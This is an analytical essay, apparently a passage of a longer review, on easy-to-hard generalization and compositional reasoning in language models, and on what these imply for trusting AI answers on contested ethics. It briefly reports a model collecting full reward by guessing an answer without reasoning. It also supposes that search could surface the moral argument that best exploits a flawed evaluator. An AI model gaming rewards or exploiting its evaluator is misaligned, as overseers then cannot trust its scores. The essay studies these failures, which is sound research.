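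Models that gave only the final answer seemed to generalize well in some tests and failed completely in others. Pruthi and colleagues traced this to different sequences of operations that produce the same result. For example, sorting the letters of "cab" and then shifting each one forward by one in the alphabet gives "bcd", and so does shifting first and then sorting. A model that has learned one order can therefore answer correctly for the other without combining the operations in a new way.

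To measure the effect, they grouped sequences that gave matching outputs on at least 1% of inputs. The models that answered directly got 70% right when every test sequence shared a group with a training sequence, and 4% when none did. On another set of functions, chosen so that no two sequences did the same thing, these models scored zero, even with only two functions.

Larger models can also benefit from such overlaps. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs. Its accuracy improved substantially when the training data included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, but only slightly otherwise. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the programs' names with random strings, so the model was not just recognizing names.

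Pruthi and colleagues propose counting a combination as new only if it does something that no training combination does. Some earlier successes may be less impressive by that standard. Kong and colleagues, for example, call a combination unseen if its particular arrangement of functions was absent from training, so an unseen combination could still do the same thing as a training combination. Such duplicates may not explain their model's success, though, because it writes out its reasoning, and in the tests by Pruthi and colleagues, models that wrote out every step succeeded even when there were no duplicates.

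## Does training on easy mathematics carry over to hard mathematics?

In the last section's experiments, models seldom learned to combine skills unless their training included some combinations. But two papers from 2024, which are the main support for the easy-to-hard argument, found that training on easy questions helps with hard ones. Both used exam or competition questions, and a pretrained model has already read a lot of text about such questions, both easy and hard.

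If training on easy questions improves a model's performance on hard ones, there are three possible explanations. The model may combine steps it learned from the easy questions. The training may make the model use an ability it already acquired in pretraining, which researchers call elicitation. Or the gain may come from checking solutions, which takes less skill than finding them.

### A solver and an evaluator trained on easy problems

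Sun and colleagues used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems, and Llemma, an open model for mathematics with 7 or 34 billion parameters. They first trained solvers, which write solutions, on problems of different difficulty levels. The table shows how many test problems of levels 4 and 5 the smaller model then solved. The worked solutions came from GPT-4 in one version of the experiment and from ChatGPT in the other.

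| Training problems | GPT-4 solutions | ChatGPT solutions |
|---|---|---|
| All levels | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Levels 1–3 only | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Levels 4–5 only | 13.0% | 15.3% |

Easy problems were about as useful for training as hard ones. The test had only about 260 hard problems, so differences of this size could be due to chance. All the solvers still failed on at least about 85% of the hard problems.

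Sun and colleagues then trained evaluators on the easy problems. The solver generated many solutions to each test problem, and an evaluator's scores served as weights in a vote on the answer. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and two give 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. A majority vote picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15, by 1.7 to 0.4.

An evaluator can help on hard problems because it doesn't need to come up with the solutions itself. A solver might find the right approach only a few times in a hundred attempts. The evaluator only has to pick out those attempts by checking whether each step follows from the earlier ones. For example, someone who has learned from easy algebra that x² = 25 allows both x = 5 and x = −5 can notice when a solution to a much harder problem leaves out the negative case.

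Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, by a larger margin on the hard problems. The larger model reached 52.5% on the whole test using weighted voting with 1,024 solutions per problem. Majority voting reached at most 46.0%, though with only 256 solutions per problem.

On medium-difficulty programming problems, a solver trained only on introductory problems succeeded in 5.3% of single attempts. When an evaluator with the same training chose among 16 attempts, the score rose to 10.7%. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct for 18.3% of the problems, so no evaluator choosing among them could have scored higher than that.

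Sun and colleagues also used the evaluator's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which let the solver practise on hard questions without their answers. The smaller model's accuracy on the whole test rose to 34.0%, above the previous best of 33.0% for a model trained on all levels. But most of the improvement was on easy problems:

| Worked solutions from | Levels 1–3, before and after | Levels 4–5, before and after |
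|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.2% to 45.4% | 12.2% to 14.9% |
| ChatGPT | 44.1% to 53.8% | 14.9% to 16.0% |

On the hard problems, these gains amount to about seven more correct answers in the first case and three in the second. Reinforcement learning on easy problems alone, with rewards only for correct final answers, came within two answers of the same results. Training on all the problems with a different algorithm lowered accuracy on the hard ones from 14.9% to 10.7%. There is therefore much stronger evidence that an evaluator trained on easy problems can select good solutions to hard ones than that it can teach a solver to produce them.

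### Easy examples for college questions

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* covers a wider range of questions:

| Dataset | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | High school | College |
| StrategyQA, general knowledge | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps |

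The main model was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The researchers gave it eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, or trained it on 160 examples. They then measured how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

share of the gap closed = (Easy − None) / (Hard − None)

Each term is the accuracy on hard test questions after easy examples, hard examples or no examples. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples close 80% of the gap between the scores with no examples and with hard ones.

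The share was usually between 70% and 100%. On ARC and MMLU, easy examples in the prompt worked as well as hard ones. Transfer was weakest when the researchers trained the model, instead of prompting it, on GSM8K, the only one of the four datasets devoted to mathematics.

Easy data can even be the better choice when people make more mistakes in labelling hard questions, and experts often disagree or err on the hardest ones. On MMLU, training on easy questions with 10% wrong answers gave better results on hard questions than training on hard questions with 20% wrong answers.

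Transfer weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. On college questions, training on eighth-grade examples closed 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade examples closed 57%. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a summary for general readers, Hase (2024) describes scores after third-grade training as almost as good as those after college training. Both descriptions can be accurate if the gap is small. For example, closing 57% of a six-point gap would leave the model less than three points behind.

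### Questions that are easy for people and hard for models

Later results are less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how well models do on a question instead of how people rate it. They collected the answers of more than 4,000 models to each of six sets of questions, including MATH, GSM8K and ARC. They then applied item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

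P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. If ability exceeds difficulty by 2, it is 88%. Fitting all the values together gives a low difficulty to questions that only weak models miss.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten difficulty bands. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one band at a time and tested them on the other nine. Gains were largest in neighbouring bands and shrank with distance. In distant bands, the models sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest band did well on the bands just above it, but its performance fell quickly in the upper half. On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer, while the Llama models showed none in most bands.

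These findings conflict with the 2024 results less than they seem to, because the comparisons differ. The 2024 paper compares training on easy examples with training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compare training on one band with no training at all. On ARC, they found almost no gain from any band, and easy data can match hard data if neither helps much. Their design may also have made harm from training more likely, since in four of the six sets a band had only about 75 to 130 questions, and five passes through so few could have harmed a model that had already received careful training. The hardest bands may also contain questions with wrong answer keys, since a wrong key makes any question look hard.

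The difficulty scores may be the more important result. Kordi and colleagues compared them with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and length, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Most correlations were weak. The number of reasoning steps correlated with the difficulty scores at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH, and answer length correlated with them at 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro.

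People and models probably find different questions hard because they learn differently. Grade levels reflect the order in which children learn a subject, but a model is trained on primary-school and university textbooks in the same run, so a fact from a college course may be no harder for it to recall. Conversely, language models can struggle with counting, which most children find easy.

This mismatch matters because premise 1 of the easy-to-hard argument concerns questions that are easy for people to check. A training set that people consider easy will include many questions that are hard for the model, so some apparent transfer from easy to hard may be transfer between questions that are about equally hard for the model. This is partly good news for developers, since people can reliably answer some of the questions that are hard for models. But it doesn't show how a model will do on questions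 that are hard for both the model and its human supervisors.

The mismatch can't fully explain the 2024 paper's results, because the paper found similar transfer with another difficulty measure, based on how readily smaller models learn each question. But that measure separated only the easiest 30% of its range from the hardest 30%, so it could have missed a decline between narrower bands of difficulty.

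### The same procedure in a different form

Competition problems differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what a model has carried over from one to another. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) used planning problems whose size and wording they could change separately. In one problem, the solver has to find the shortest time needed to mow a lawn. Getting the mower out takes 5 minutes, checking the fuel takes 5, checking the parts takes 15, starting the mower takes 5 and mowing takes 60. The two checks can happen at the same time, so the answer is 5 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 85 minutes. In general, the solver has to find the chain of dependent steps that takes the most time.

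Lin and colleagues wrote each problem as a description in words, as a graph with numbered steps and their times, and as a Python function with its input. The same procedure solves all three versions.

Training Qwen models on small problems improved their performance on larger ones in the same form with every method except fine-tuning on answers without reasoning. Reinforcement learning helped most. Transfer to problems in a different form was close to zero or negative. Given a problem in words, a model trained on graphs added up the times of all the steps, including those that could overlap.

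The result was similar for harder mathematics. A small Qwen model trained on problems from levels 4 and 5 of MATH, written as Python code, solved 58.5% of the test problems written as code but only 24.0% of those written in words. When trained on problems written in words, it solved 40.5% of the test problems written in words.

The graph training did help, though, once the model had also trained on worded problems. A model trained on graphs and then on worded problems solved 78.2% of the worded test problems, compared with 69.8% for a model trained for the same number of steps on worded problems alone.

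These results support easy-to-hard transfer within one kind of problem, but they count against relying on it across subjects. Transfer failed when a graph problem was rewritten in words, even though the procedure for solving it stayed the same. Moving from mathematics to questions people can't check would usually change both the form and the procedure.

### Newer tests with reinforcement learning

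The usual form of reinforcement learning on mathematics compares several attempts at the same problem. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training signal for attempt i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − average of r over all attempts

If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets a training signal of 0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. If all eight fail, every signal is zero. Practice on easier problems is meant to raise the chance of a first success on harder ones.

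Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tested this with problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model almost never solved, even with up to 128 attempts. Adding an equal number of problems that the model solved about 30% of the time sped up early progress on the hard ones, but it then stopped at a lower level than with the hard problems alone. Adding even easier problems, which the model solved 60% of the time, led to still worse results.

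Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving a model on problems where it already earns rewards, which hinders progress on problems where it earns none. In a small experiment, training on an easy problem alongside a hard one made the model learn the hard problem more slowly than training on the hard problem alone. The slowdown was smaller when the two problems were closely related.

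Adding the opening lines of a human-written solution to the prompt for each hard problem did help. The model learned to finish these solutions and then to solve some of the problems unaided. But this requires people to have solved the hard problems already, and a premise of the easy-to-hard argument is that they can't always do so.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that medium problems gave two Qwen models the largest gains, easy ones gave smaller but stable gains, and hard ones helped least. Easy and medium problems together worked better than the full dataset. The rare successes on hard problems were sometimes harmful because the model had guessed the answer. In one geometry problem, it wrote "40" without reasoning and received the full reward. Sun and colleagues found a similar effect in 2024. Reinforcement learning on hard problems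 alone, with the correct answers available, lowered accuracy on hard test problems from 12.2% to 9.2%.

Practice on easier problems can also help a model learn a hard task. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a model that earned no reward on a hard task until the researchers added all their easier versions of it to the training data. Not every easy set worked by itself, and nobody could predict which would. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that, after hundreds or thousands of training steps, models can learn programming problems they initially never solve, but that loosely related easier problems do not reliably help. How closely the easy problems resemble the hard ones may explain much of the disagreement. Qu and colleagues mostly mixed in arbitrary problems, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of a well-chosen series of problems leading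 up to one hard task.

The disagreement may also reflect how researchers decide which problems are hard. Many call a problem hard if a model fails it in all eight attempts, but a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all eight 43% of the time. According to *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), labels based on 8 to 16 attempts reach an agreement of only 0.63 to 0.73, and reaching 0.90 would take about 242 attempts. With training, models did improve on problems that earlier work had called unlearnable, at about a third of the normal rate. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports little or no improvement on hard groups of problems, even when training concentrates on them.

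### Composition, elicitation or checking?

Many of these results fit all three explanations. If a model does better on level 5 problems after training on level 1, it may have recombined steps, recovered something from pretraining or become better at noticing its own mistakes. The decline with distance that Kordi and colleagues found doesn't separate composition from elicitation either, because a much harder question probably shares fewer steps with the training questions and also looks less like them.

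Ten high-school questions in a prompt can't contain the steps needed for college physics, chemistry and computer science, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining. The 2024 paper therefore favours the explanation that the examples elicited skills the models already had, rather than teaching them new ones. Trivially simple questions in the same format gave different results, so the examples did more than show the answer format.

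*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) also tested this with a form of distillation in which a student model writes its own solutions and learns from a teacher model's score for each token. The difficulty of the training problems made almost no difference. Problems the teacher always solved worked as well as problems it never solved, and grade-school problems gave over 80% of the usual gain on competition mathematics. Students also improved on long problems made by joining several together, although their training contained none. If students improved by learning solution steps from the training problems, the choice of problems should have mattered more.

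Li and colleagues conclude that the student learns the teacher's way of reasoning. Transfer was strongest when both models came from the same base model, which suggests that the student already had much of what it needed. But a teacher that can do hard mathematics gives far more information than a person marking easy answers, so the result does not show that human supervision on easy problems would work as well.

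Elicitation can't be the whole explanation if models learn to solve problems that were beyond them. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the starting model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in any of its allowed attempts. After reinforcement learning, it reliably found solutions within 16 attempts. Training the model to imitate its own successful answers brought faster gains at first, but they soon levelled off. The starting model's success rate may have been too low to detect rather than zero, but this is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than bring out complete solutions the model already produces.

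The voting experiments by Sun and colleagues are the clearest evidence that learning to check solutions carries over from easy problems to hard ones, because the solver stayed the same and only the method of choosing among its solutions changed. They don't show why the evaluator worked on hard problems. One clue is that evaluators trained only to predict whether the final answer was right agreed more closely with labels for individual steps than with final-answer labels. They seem to have learned to recognize bad steps, and a bad step in an easy problem is usually also bad in a hard one. The compositional structure of mathematics may therefore help a model check solutions more than find them. However, Sun and colleagues built the evaluators from Llemma, which had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, so part of the carryover may also come from eliciting abilities Llemma already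 had.

Composition has the least direct support as an explanation of how solvers improve. OMEGA and the atomic training experiments in the last section are the most direct tests of it, and they showed little transfer from separate skills. Lin and colleagues' results on larger planning problems are better evidence for it, but their training problems already required the model to combine several steps.

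If elicitation explains most of the transfer, success on hard mathematics depends on the pretraining text, which included many hard problems that people had already solved. The 2024 paper could not rule out that some of its test questions were in that text. It also warns that its results may not extend to questions that people cannot answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific ones.

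## Is mathematical competence in models less compositional than the argument assumes?

According to premise 3 of the easy-to-hard argument, hard mathematics problems consist of easy steps, so training on easy problems should help with hard ones. How much the failures count against this premise depends on what "compositional" means.

The failures do not affect claim A, that hard problems break down into simpler steps, because the claim is about the problems rather than the models.

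These results are strong evidence against the general form of claim C, that a model which can do the steps will also succeed on new combinations of them. Models trained on two skills separately improved little on problems that needed both. But models trained on some combinations often succeeded on others, so a narrower version of the claim is still tenable.

The evidence is mixed on claim B, that the computation inside a model follows a decomposition of the problem. Some transformers compute and reuse the same intermediate results that a person would. But a model can do this and still fail, as Llama 3.1 8B often did with questions about months. A wrong answer to a compound problem is therefore weak evidence that a model has no procedure.

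The answer is a qualified yes, because models combine separately learned skills much less reliably than premise 3 requires. It is less clear what their mathematical ability consists of. They might match patterns, follow a sound procedure with occasional errors, rely on search and checking, or compose in ways they learned from compound examples. These accounts have different consequences for moral questions.

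### Pattern matching

Dziri and colleagues gave the best-known version of this account, in which models match new problems to pieces of old ones. They argue that a transformer generates tokens one at a time without an overall grasp of the task, so it doesn't learn the rule even from fully worked solutions.

Zhao and colleagues think that models learn the strongest correlations first, and they give an example of how this can cause errors. Small transformers learning to compare four-digit numbers soon managed pairs such as 5293 and 6293, which differ only in the thousands digit. When the models began to learn when to answer "equal", they temporarily got worse at those pairs, because the three matching digits were evidence for equality. A learner with the rule "compare the first digits that differ" would not have had this conflict.

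If this account is right, even the best case for easy-to-hard transfer is weak. Arithmetic has exact rules, and its training data can be generated as needed, yet GPT-3 still could not handle slightly longer numbers. Transfer would presumably be weaker in subjects with vaguer rules and fewer examples, though this is an inference. Dziri and colleagues concluded more narrowly that transformers should be used for tasks that have few steps or tolerate some error, or be combined with a separate planner.

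Pattern matching explains models' failures better than their successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that rules of thumb can't account for performance that holds up when conditions change. Its example is a person who navigates a city by a rule about right turns, and who would do much worse in a different city or if one of the turns were blocked. A rule of thumb that works only in a narrow range would hardly explain why Bai's multiplication model succeeds on new numbers.

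A pattern that gives the right product for any two four-digit numbers is hard to tell apart from a rule, though a defender could still say that the model had matched a very general pattern. The pattern-matching account makes testable predictions only when its defenders specify how widely a pattern applies. They could do this for GPT-3, but not for the leading models of 2026, whose training data is secret.

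### Slips in a known procedure

People who know how to do long multiplication still make mistakes. Cognitive scientists describe such cases using Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, the knowledge behind an ability, and performance, what someone does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf contrast a student who performs well without competence by cheating with a knowledgeable student who fails because of anxiety. They observe that researchers often use the distinction to discount a model's successes but hardly ever to excuse its failures.

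Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), apply the distinction to addition. Anyone can do only a finite number of sums, but they hold that a person who knows addition has an unlimited competence, held back by limited memory and attention. Their evidence is that people often do better with more time, more motivation, or pencil and paper, none of which teaches them anything new about the task.

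By this test, many failures of language models look like failures of performance. GPT-5, for example, multiplied far more accurately when it could reason at length. A person who had to add two 50-digit numbers without writing anything down would probably fail too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that comparisons with people can be uneven because human participants may get instructions and practice trials that models don't.

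Other failures come from how a model receives text. A model may process "strawberry" as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) therefore compares miscounting letters to a limit of perception rather than of thought. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against a double standard in which researchers expect near-perfect scores from a model but overlook people's mistakes.

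Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the 1980s could not have an unlimited competence. A Turing machine can use a longer tape without changing its program, but adding memory to a network meant adding units, which changed the network itself. A transformer that writes out its intermediate steps partly escapes this objection, since it can lengthen its text while its parameters stay the same. This is an inference from later technology, although Fodor and Pylyshyn did allow that a network could imitate a Turing machine.

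Not everyone accepts that the distinction applies to language models. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) discusses sentences that nest one clause inside another, such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved." People who know the grammar still find these hard, probably because they run out of working memory. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how a language model handles them. That may be true of grammar, but it is no longer a good general description of models, because reasoning at length greatly changes their results in arithmetic.

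A better objection starts from what Fodor and Pylyshyn call systematicity. Someone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", because both sentences consist of the same parts. A tourist who has memorized a phrase book might know only one of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn also expect a mind that can draw an inference in one case to be able to draw it in others of the same logical form, though they would not be surprised if it managed a short inference but not a long one. By their standard, a model that fails on longer numbers could still have real competence, but failing on a reworded version of the same problem is more worrying.

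Jiang and Zhai (2026) tested rewording in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used a program to describe a line of people in shuffled sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asked whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version of each problem rephrases some sentences in reverse ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles the sentences again. The rule stays the same as the line grows from 4 people to 1,024.

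GPT-5-mini got 70% of the original problems and 72% of the reworded ones right, but it got both versions right only 55% of the time, not much more than the 50% or so expected if its answers to the two versions were unrelated. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original problems fell from 93% to 71% when "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind". It answered "yes" to 78% of the left-and-right questions, although "yes" was correct for only half of them.

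The questions can be answered without a long chain of inference, so such chains can't be the whole difficulty. The people at the two ends of the line each appear in only one sentence, while everyone else appears in two. If the only sentence about Amy puts her in front of someone, she is first in line. A model could therefore fail just by overlooking or misreading one sentence, and Jiang and Zhai warn that you can't tell from the errors which stage of the reasoning went wrong.

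More reasoning again helped. GPT-5.4 got 77% of the original problems right without reasoning and 99.9% at its high reasoning setting. On lines of 2,048 people, however, it got 94% right at the high setting with the original wording and 65% with the reworded version. These longest problems also used a different mix of presentations, so length may not be the only reason for the drop. Still, someone who understands "in front of" should not find "behind" so much harder.

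Some arithmetic errors are also unlike those humans make. Bie and colleagues found that certain models frequently gave sums far longer than the correct answer, sometimes by thousands of digits. They conclude that models add in a way that is neither strictly human-like nor purely compositional.

The distinction between competence and performance is useful only if its defenders say in advance which changes should help a model, such as more time, and which should make no difference, such as a synonym. Otherwise they could call every failure a limit on performance, and no error would count against competence. By this test, performance errors explain a large share of the failures on long sums and much less of the sensitivity to wording.

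### Search and checking

A model can solve hard problems without being reliable if something else picks out its successes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 500 attempts include a success 99.3% of the time. Everything then depends on the checker. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt and also lets through a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted attempts that are correct is

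p / (p + (1 − p)f)

which for p = 1% gives:

| Wrong attempts the checker accepts | Accepted attempts that are correct |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |

On this account, transfer from easy to hard mathematics depends more on reliable checks than on composition. Sun and colleagues' voting experiments support this for competition problems. Extending this to the most advanced mathematics is an inference, but a natural one, because programs can check formal proofs almost perfectly.

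Attempted proofs of VP ≠ VNP are a good test case. For a table of numbers with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both formulas have far more terms for larger tables, but mathematicians know fast methods for computing the determinant. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured VP ≠ VNP, which means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

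On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate AI-written proofs of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The blog Computational Complexity (2026) called the result the most important of the year so far in its field. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an internal version of Claude found Anthropic's 70-page proof. Both companies also released versions for Lean, a program that checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones.

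A checked proof establishes claim A for its theorem, since it reaches the result by small valid steps. It leaves open how reliably the model combines steps (claim C), because it doesn't show how many attempts failed. It also leaves claim B open, because a proof that came from systematic decomposition can look the same as one that came from many lucky guesses.

But checking alone isn't enough to find a long proof. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, and at each step the model guesses among ten options, only one of which leads to the theorem. If the checker tests only finished proofs, the model needs about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts. If the checker could identify the right option at every step, 10,000 tries would be enough. Lean can't do that, because it only recognizes whether a step is valid, and countless valid steps don't lead to the theorem. Someone or something still has to choose which intermediate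 results are worth proving, and in these cases the model presumably did much of the choosing.

This is the best objection to explaining mathematical success by search and checking alone. A model with a checker can succeed even if its composition is unreliable, but it still needs some ability to compose. Root.cz also reports that many of the new results from that week share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. Applying one framework to several problems looks like composition at a high level. It might also mean that one attempt led to a discovery and the others started from it.

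Tests with fixed answers provide a different kind of evidence, because the model has to commit to an answer without a program to reject its wrong attempts. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by the research organization Epoch AI. A model that often got one of many dependent steps wrong could not score so high unless it also caught its own mistakes. The score is evidence against the view that models can't compose at all. It doesn't show that they learned to compose from easy problems, since their training may have included many problems of similar difficulty.

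Models can also score high on hard problems and still get easy ones wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They scored 100% on the groups of questions when one success was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

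If each answer independently had a 3% chance of being wrong, about 11% of sets of four would contain a mistake, so occasional mistakes could explain most of that gap. The test is not good evidence about composition because images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong. It does show that a checker is useful, even on easy questions. A person who can recognize the right answer benefits from the 100%, while a person who can't has to rely on the model's consistency. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress in consistency over the previous six months.

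### Coverage

The experiments on separate and combined skills suggest instead that models do learn to compose if their training includes compound problems, as He and colleagues argue. In their tests, practice on single insertions and deletions hardly helped, regardless of how often a sequence switched between the two, which suggests that such practice doesn't teach models to switch between them.

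If they are right, the useful question is which situations the training covered, and the failures of 2023 are no longer strong evidence about current models. Proofs, programs and long worked solutions contain many steps that people have already combined. Training on more of them could explain why newer models compose better, though this is an inference.

Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably call Yuan's model only partly systematic. People who understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John" without seeing examples of it. Yuan's model needed practice on pairs of functions before it could handle three, but it didn't need to see every combination.

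Coverage can't be the whole explanation either. In another experiment, He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on worked solutions to the insert-and-delete sequences. It did well on sequences of the training sizes, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. A model trained with reinforcement learning on problems of the same kind held up better. How a model trains therefore matters as well as what it trains on, as it did for Bai's two multiplication models.

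This account also risks being circular, because if researchers take every failure as proof that training missed something, no failure can count against it. They can avoid this by measuring training coverage before they test, as Pruthi and colleagues did with small transformers. For a leading commercial model, only the developer could do that.

Of the four accounts, coverage has the best support from controlled experiments, because researchers changed the training problems and observed whether composition improved. The search and checking account probably explains more of the recent record in research mathematics, where a model can fail many times with little harm. Both accounts are compatible with frequent slips, and neither supports premise 3 as it stands.

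### Consequences for contested ethics

The experimental papers do not discuss contested moral questions. Dancy has argued that moral reasons are holistic, and Bentham's Bulldog has discussed trusting AI systems on philosophy if they do well on subjects where their answers can be checked. The links between those arguments and the experiments are inferences.

Holism is an objection to the easy-to-hard argument because, if it is true, moral reasons don't have fixed roles the way digits and proof steps do. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a similar condition for language, that a word must contribute roughly the same meaning to every sentence it appears in. Idioms don't meet this condition, so knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help with "kicked the bucket". On a holist view, a moral reason's contribution would change with context much more often than a word's meaning does.

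This difference matters less if models don't get better at hard mathematics by combining parts with fixed roles. Ethics might lack such parts and still allow the kind of transfer that mathematics shows. But if search and checking explain that transfer, ethics has a more serious problem, because people don't agree on how to check a contested moral answer.

Lean relies on people accepting its rules for valid steps and agreeing that the formal statement it checks expresses the question they meant to ask. A program could check whether a moral conclusion follows from stated premises, but people who disagree about pushing someone off a footbridge usually disagree about the premises. The available substitutes are consistency, agreement between models, and human approval, and a wrong answer can have all three. More search could make things worse, because the moral argument that a flawed evaluator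 scores highest among thousands may be the one that best exploits the flaw.

Holism is also a problem for the evaluator. If the force of moral reasons changes with context, an evaluator that learned from easy cases to approve of keeping promises might approve of keeping one even when it carries no weight.

Carl Shulman's plan is to trust whichever AI system does best on checkable questions. It doesn't depend on composition, but it has the same difficulty. A system could do best by producing many candidate answers for a checker to sort through, which wouldn't work on questions that have no checker. Developers following the plan would learn more by measuring how often a system's first answer is right, and how often it stays right when they reword the question.

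Suppose instead that transfer in mathematics does depend on composition. Then the argument has a problem whether or not moral reasons are holistic, because models are unreliable at composing mathematical skills they learned separately. How serious the problem is depends on why composition fails.

If models match patterns, holism is a less direct problem than it seems. A model that compares whole cases, instead of adding up fixed weights for each consideration, could learn from examples that threats cancel promises. It would be least reliable on cases unlike any in its training, which include many contested questions, such as those about new technologies.

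If the failures are slips, developers could ask the model the same moral question many times and take the majority answer. This helps only if the model already has a sound method and its mistakes are independent, and in ethics nobody can confirm that the method is sound by looking at the answers. Jiang and Zhai's method would still be useful, because comparing answers to two wordings requires no answer key. It can expose a judgment that changes with the wording, but not a mistake the model makes under both wordings. It can also be unclear whether two wordings describe the same moral case. Some philosophers think "killing" and "letting die" differ morally, while others think the choice of words changes nothing important.

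If coverage matters most, developers could train models on moral cases that combine several considerations. Fodor and Pylyshyn's account of the word "good" suggests how this might work. A good book is good to read and a good rest leaves a person refreshed, but they think "good" has one meaning throughout, roughly "answers to the relevant interest". A single rule about promises might similarly take account of how each promise came about. A model could learn the rule from promises made freely, under threat or because of a lie, since people largely agree about those. As with mathematical skills, the training could not include every combination, so the model would have to generalize to most of them. People disagree about the verdict in contested cases, so nobody could label those cases reliably, and the model's answers there would depend entirely on how well it generalized from the rest.
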